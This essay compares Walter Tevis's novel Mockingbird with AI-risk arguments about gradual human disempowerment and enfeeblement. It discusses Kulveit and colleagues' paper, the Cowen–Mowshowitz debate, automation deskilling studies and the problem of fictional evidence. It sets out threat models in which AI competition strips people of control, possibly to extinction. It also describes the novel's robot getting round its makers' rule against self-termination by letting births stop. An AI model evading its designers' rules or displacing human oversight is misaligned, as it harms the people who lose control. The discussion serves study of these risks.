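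AI could remove the economy's dependence on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas want wages, and they can afford it because they earn wages themselves. If machines come to do most jobs better and more cheaply, the money now paid in wages will go elsewhere, and what people want will have less influence on what the economy produces. This can happen without any company wanting it, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. People will also stop training for work that they expect machines to take, which will make the machines more necessary when they arrive.

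Something similar could happen to governments. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and can listen less to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. A government funded by taxes from AI would be in much the same position, and if its soldiers and police were automated, it would not have to worry about whether they would obey. In culture, harmful beliefs have been limited because a belief that ruins its believers eventually has none left. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief in circulation without human believers.

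Using one of these systems to correct another could ease one problem while worsening another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which would make the political problem worse. The paper distinguishes *relative* disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide less and less, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer get the land, energy and materials they need to live. It argues that the process could end in extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

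### Whether competition would protect people

The economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but was "very far from convinced". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his response at length and answers it in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Cowen doubts that humans were ever in control. He also observes that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies hardly ever gang up on harmless individuals because they cannot coordinate well enough. He expects AIs to have the same trouble coordinating. He thinks American and Chinese systems are unlikely to collude and ownership will probably be widespread, so he considers "checks and balances forever" the likelier outcome.

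Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't depend on collusion. If AIs compete with one another, that competition pushes people out. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argue that the links between economy, culture and state can carry harmful influence as easily as good influence. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes.

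Mowshowitz is right about collusion. Cowen's question about control weakens the paper less than it seems to, because the argument needs only the weaker premise that institutions have had to keep people alive, fairly healthy and more or less willing. It is harder to explain why millions of people who own AIs that work for them should lose their influence. Mowshowitz thinks that owners will have to let their AIs act alone, since those who keep interfering will fall behind, and he suggests adding this to the paper's six core claims. His prediction is plausible, but it depends on how much of a disadvantage a little human supervision will be, which nobody knows yet. Kulveit and colleagues recommend that governments require supervision by law, but they expect companies to look for ways round such laws and countries without them to grow richer.

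### Enfeeblement and *WALL-E*

People could lose their influence in this way while remaining as capable as they are now, whereas enfeeblement means that people themselves become less capable. Writers on AI risk have often explained enfeeblement with a film. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika defined it as an erosion of know-how that ends in complete dependence on machines, "not unlike scenarios in the film WALL-E".

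Dan Hendrycks used *WALL-E* again in March 2023, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, where he warned that humans might lose effective control if AIs made the world more complex while making people less capable. That June, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. The center also warns of enfeeblement on its website, in a passage on the race between companies to automate, but does not mention the film there. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, also uses *WALL-E* and adds that people may lose the ability to recognise when a machine's advice is wrong.

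The Center illustrates enfeeblement with *WALL-E*, which has the advantage of being widely seen, but it could have used *Mockingbird* for most of the same points. Perry and Carpenter, the officials who forget to record the call about reading, are good examples of people who no longer know what they have lost.

Rousse thinks that accounts based on lost knowledge or autonomy miss a deeper loss, that of meaningful engagement with the world and other people. On this view, enfeeblement gradually weakens people's capacity to find out what matters to them, commit to it and act on it together. This account is the closest to Tevis's own concerns, since he cared more about whether Bentley could love anybody than whether he could mend a toaster.

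### Where the novel fits the argument

Tevis's robots take over the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, one job at a time, without a conquest. The remaining human officials are much like the politicians in their paper, who keep their titles while AI systems do most of the governing. The sleepy mayor of New York, for example, still has his counter and his chair. The paper also suggests that drugs for pleasant states of mind, roughly equivalent to the novel's sopors, could be plentiful in an economy that no longer supplies people with necessities.

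The novel matches these arguments most closely in its depiction of schools. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in public education largely because they needed capable workers and motivated soldiers. In Bentley's childhood nobody needs either, and he learns to count only to ten. Tevis doesn't give this explanation himself, but it explains the state boarding schools better than laziness does. A government with no use for educated people might still keep its schools open just to house the children.

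Tevis's machines are falling apart, while those in the argument about AI keep getting better, so lost skills relate differently to the loss of control. In *Mockingbird*, ignorance is disastrous because things break and no living person can mend them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* includes a danger of this kind, that weakened people and institutions might mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations. The novel's population computers are one such technology. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, people would lose influence even if the machines worked perfectly and everybody stayed well educated, because employers and governments would have cheaper alternatives to people.

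Bentley's reading would therefore help him less in the world that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It gives him an advantage in New York because almost nobody else there can read, including the robots he has to deal with. If machines read, wrote and planned better than he did, reading would still make him happier and more interesting, but it would give him no more power than his neighbours had. This is why *Mockingbird* illustrates enfeeblement much better than it illustrates gradual disempowerment.

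Competition, which drives the process in the paper, is also missing from the novel. New York has no rival city, and its shops don't try to outsell one another. People handed over their work because it was easier, and anyone who wants some of it back can usually have it. When Mary Lou gives up her pills, she doesn't lose a job to someone who still takes them. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to be worse off than those who go along, which would make refusal far harder than it is for her.

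Reading is also illegal in the novel, but the present argument about AI doesn't depend on a ban. *Letter from an unplugged region of my mind*, an essay from June 2026, compares literacy after AI to a motorway system whose entry roads have decayed from disuse. Middle-aged readers would gradually lose the habit, and few younger people would make the effort to acquire it while a device could summarise anything for them. The writer and teacher Jac Mullen, quoted in Daily Nous' *AI and the Ecological Accomplishment of Literacy*, calls widespread literacy "a costly ecological accomplishment" that can erode quickly if societies stop investing in it. These are arguments, not measurements, but they fit the novel better than its ban on reading might suggest. In Tevis's history, people had mostly stopped reading of their own accord, and almost no one still reads when Spofforth enforces the law against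 Bentley.

Spofforth fits the argument badly. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose their influence without any deliberate action by an AI, but no children are born in *Mockingbird* because one robot wants to die and has left the machinery that prevents births running. His makers gave him a reason to do this when they forbade him to end his life while there were people to serve. This is closer to an older worry about AI, that designers will give a machine a rule without foreseeing what the machine will do to follow or get round it. The novel combines the two dangers, since Spofforth could never have succeeded if people had still been paying attention.

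The last difference is in how things end. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that could be effectively irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, in practice, people may keep the legal right to switch a system off but be unable to do so because they have no workable alternative. It proposes independent backup systems, people who have kept the relevant expertise, and tested procedures for changing over. Nobody in Tevis's New York has any of these. Bentley and Mary Lou recover as individuals, but it is hard to see how two people with a baby and some books could recover a society's knowledge of how to run its machines, so Tevis's hope for them is believable mainly because they are leaving the city.

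### Who brings the novel into the discussion

Few writers on AI draw on *Mockingbird*, and no AI safety paper appears to cite it. The people who connect it with technology are mostly essayists, bloggers and other novelists, usually more interested in reading than in AI.

Matthew Wardour, a writer in England, makes the fullest case in an essay for *Merion West*. In his reading, the novel's people first stopped teaching one another why things work, and later stopped teaching how. He sees a similarity to people today, who think their devices serve them but have begun to let those devices control how they live. But he mainly wants to persuade people to read old books, and his evidence that they no longer do is largely his own experience and his dislike of Twitter. He didn't read books until he was eighteen, which may be why Bentley's discovery of reading moves him so much.

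The blogger duhrer (2010) drew a plainer lesson in *"Mockingbird" by Walter Tevis*, years before chatbots. Few people today understand how the things they use every day work, and the novel extends this until almost nobody understands the machines that keep life going. If the machine that makes clothes leaves out zips, people do without them. On Penguin Random House's page for the novel, a fellow writer says that *Mockingbird* "stings" harder than other novels about the dangers of computerisation because its people have lost the ability to read. That fear is understandable in a writer, but it has little to do with who controls the economy.

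Writers who want a story about AI and dependence generally choose one other than *Mockingbird*. In an interview with Scientific American, the historian Jill Lepore chose E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground in the care of a machine that eventually breaks down. *Noah, AI and Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on Kulveit and colleagues, cites Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, a novel about surveillance. Hargadon (2026), in *Science Fiction and AI*, discusses stories about people who surrender their thinking to machines and stories about people who cannot manage when the machines fail. *Mockingbird* would fit both groups, but he turns to Orwell, Huxley and Asimov.

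### Whether people lose skills when machines do the work

Hargadon distinguishes between people giving a tool a minor task so they can think about something harder and people letting the tool think for them until they can no longer think for themselves. The second happens in the novel, but the evidence that AI is causing it now is limited. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) writes that despite the talk of people losing skills, there "isn't a lot of great literature" on the latest AI. He relies mostly on older research into automation.

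In a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. This is consistent with the idea that AI enfeebles people, but the survey relied on workers' own accounts of their effort and cannot show that confidence in AI led them to think less. People who already dislike checking things may be more likely to trust AI. Thinking less hard about a task is also different from being unable to do it, as when someone who can do arithmetic uses a calculator.

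In 2026, Sharma and colleagues instead examined real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also written *Gradual Disempowerment*. Collins reports that the team found patterns in which conversations undermined users' autonomy, and that the potential for this seemed to be increasing. Conversations are better evidence of what people hand over to AI than their recollections are, but they don't show what the same people could do without it. Researchers would need to test people before they started using AI and again later without it.

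The older research explains more clearly how the damage might happen. In "Ironies of Automation," published in 1983, three years after *Mockingbird*, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the routine work and leave emergencies to the operator, but operators used to get their practice from the routine work. Endsley and Kiris found in 1995 that operators taken "out of the loop" by automation had more trouble noticing errors and stepping in than those who did the task by hand. In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants who had an imperfect decision aid did worse than those who had none.

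This work supports the early stages of Tevis's story, since it shows that people who rely on machines can become less attentive and worse at taking over when something goes wrong. It gives much less support to the later stages, in which a whole population loses a skill as basic as reading and forgets that it ever existed, because that would take generations and no experiment lasts that long. Handing work to a machine is also not always a mistake. Collins himself has argued for handing over more decisions, because research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 has shown that statistical prediction can outdo human judgement in some fields. He expects trouble later, once competition has taken people out of the decisions altogether.

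In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks worries that people may stop learning to understand one another if they can have an AI agent made to suit them. He cites research linking social isolation to about a 50 per cent higher risk of dementia, and poor social relationships to a 29 per cent higher risk of heart disease. These findings suggest that a rule like the novel's Privacy would be bad for people's health. They don't show that AI companions isolate anybody, and the link may partly run the other way, since illness can cut people off from their friends.

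### What a novel can be evidence for

None of this evidence comes from the novel, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, would say that none could. In 2007 he objected to what he called generalising from fictional evidence. He argued that authors choose events to suit the story, so those events are not evidence of how often such things happen in the world. A vivid story can still make one future feel likely, so that people ignore the many others that nobody has filmed or written about. Even people who argue that the future will not resemble a particular film are still taking their topic from that film.

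Tevis would probably have agreed, at least about his own book, since he told Earl Ingersoll that he was not trying to predict the future. The machines in *Mockingbird* break down because he wanted a dying city, and Spofforth wants to die because Tevis once wanted to. Neither is evidence that real machines will decay or that a real robot will despair.

Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against Hendrycks and Mazeika, who define enfeeblement first and mention *WALL-E* only to help readers picture it. But the film adds details that the definition leaves out. Its spaceship still works after seven centuries and its passengers are plump and cheerful, so readers may think that weight gain is the worst effect of enfeeblement. Readers who picture *Mockingbird* instead will worry about machines breaking down and no children being born. To understand Kulveit and colleagues, readers would have to imagine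 a world that neither story shows, one that is rich and efficient but full of capable people whom nobody needs.
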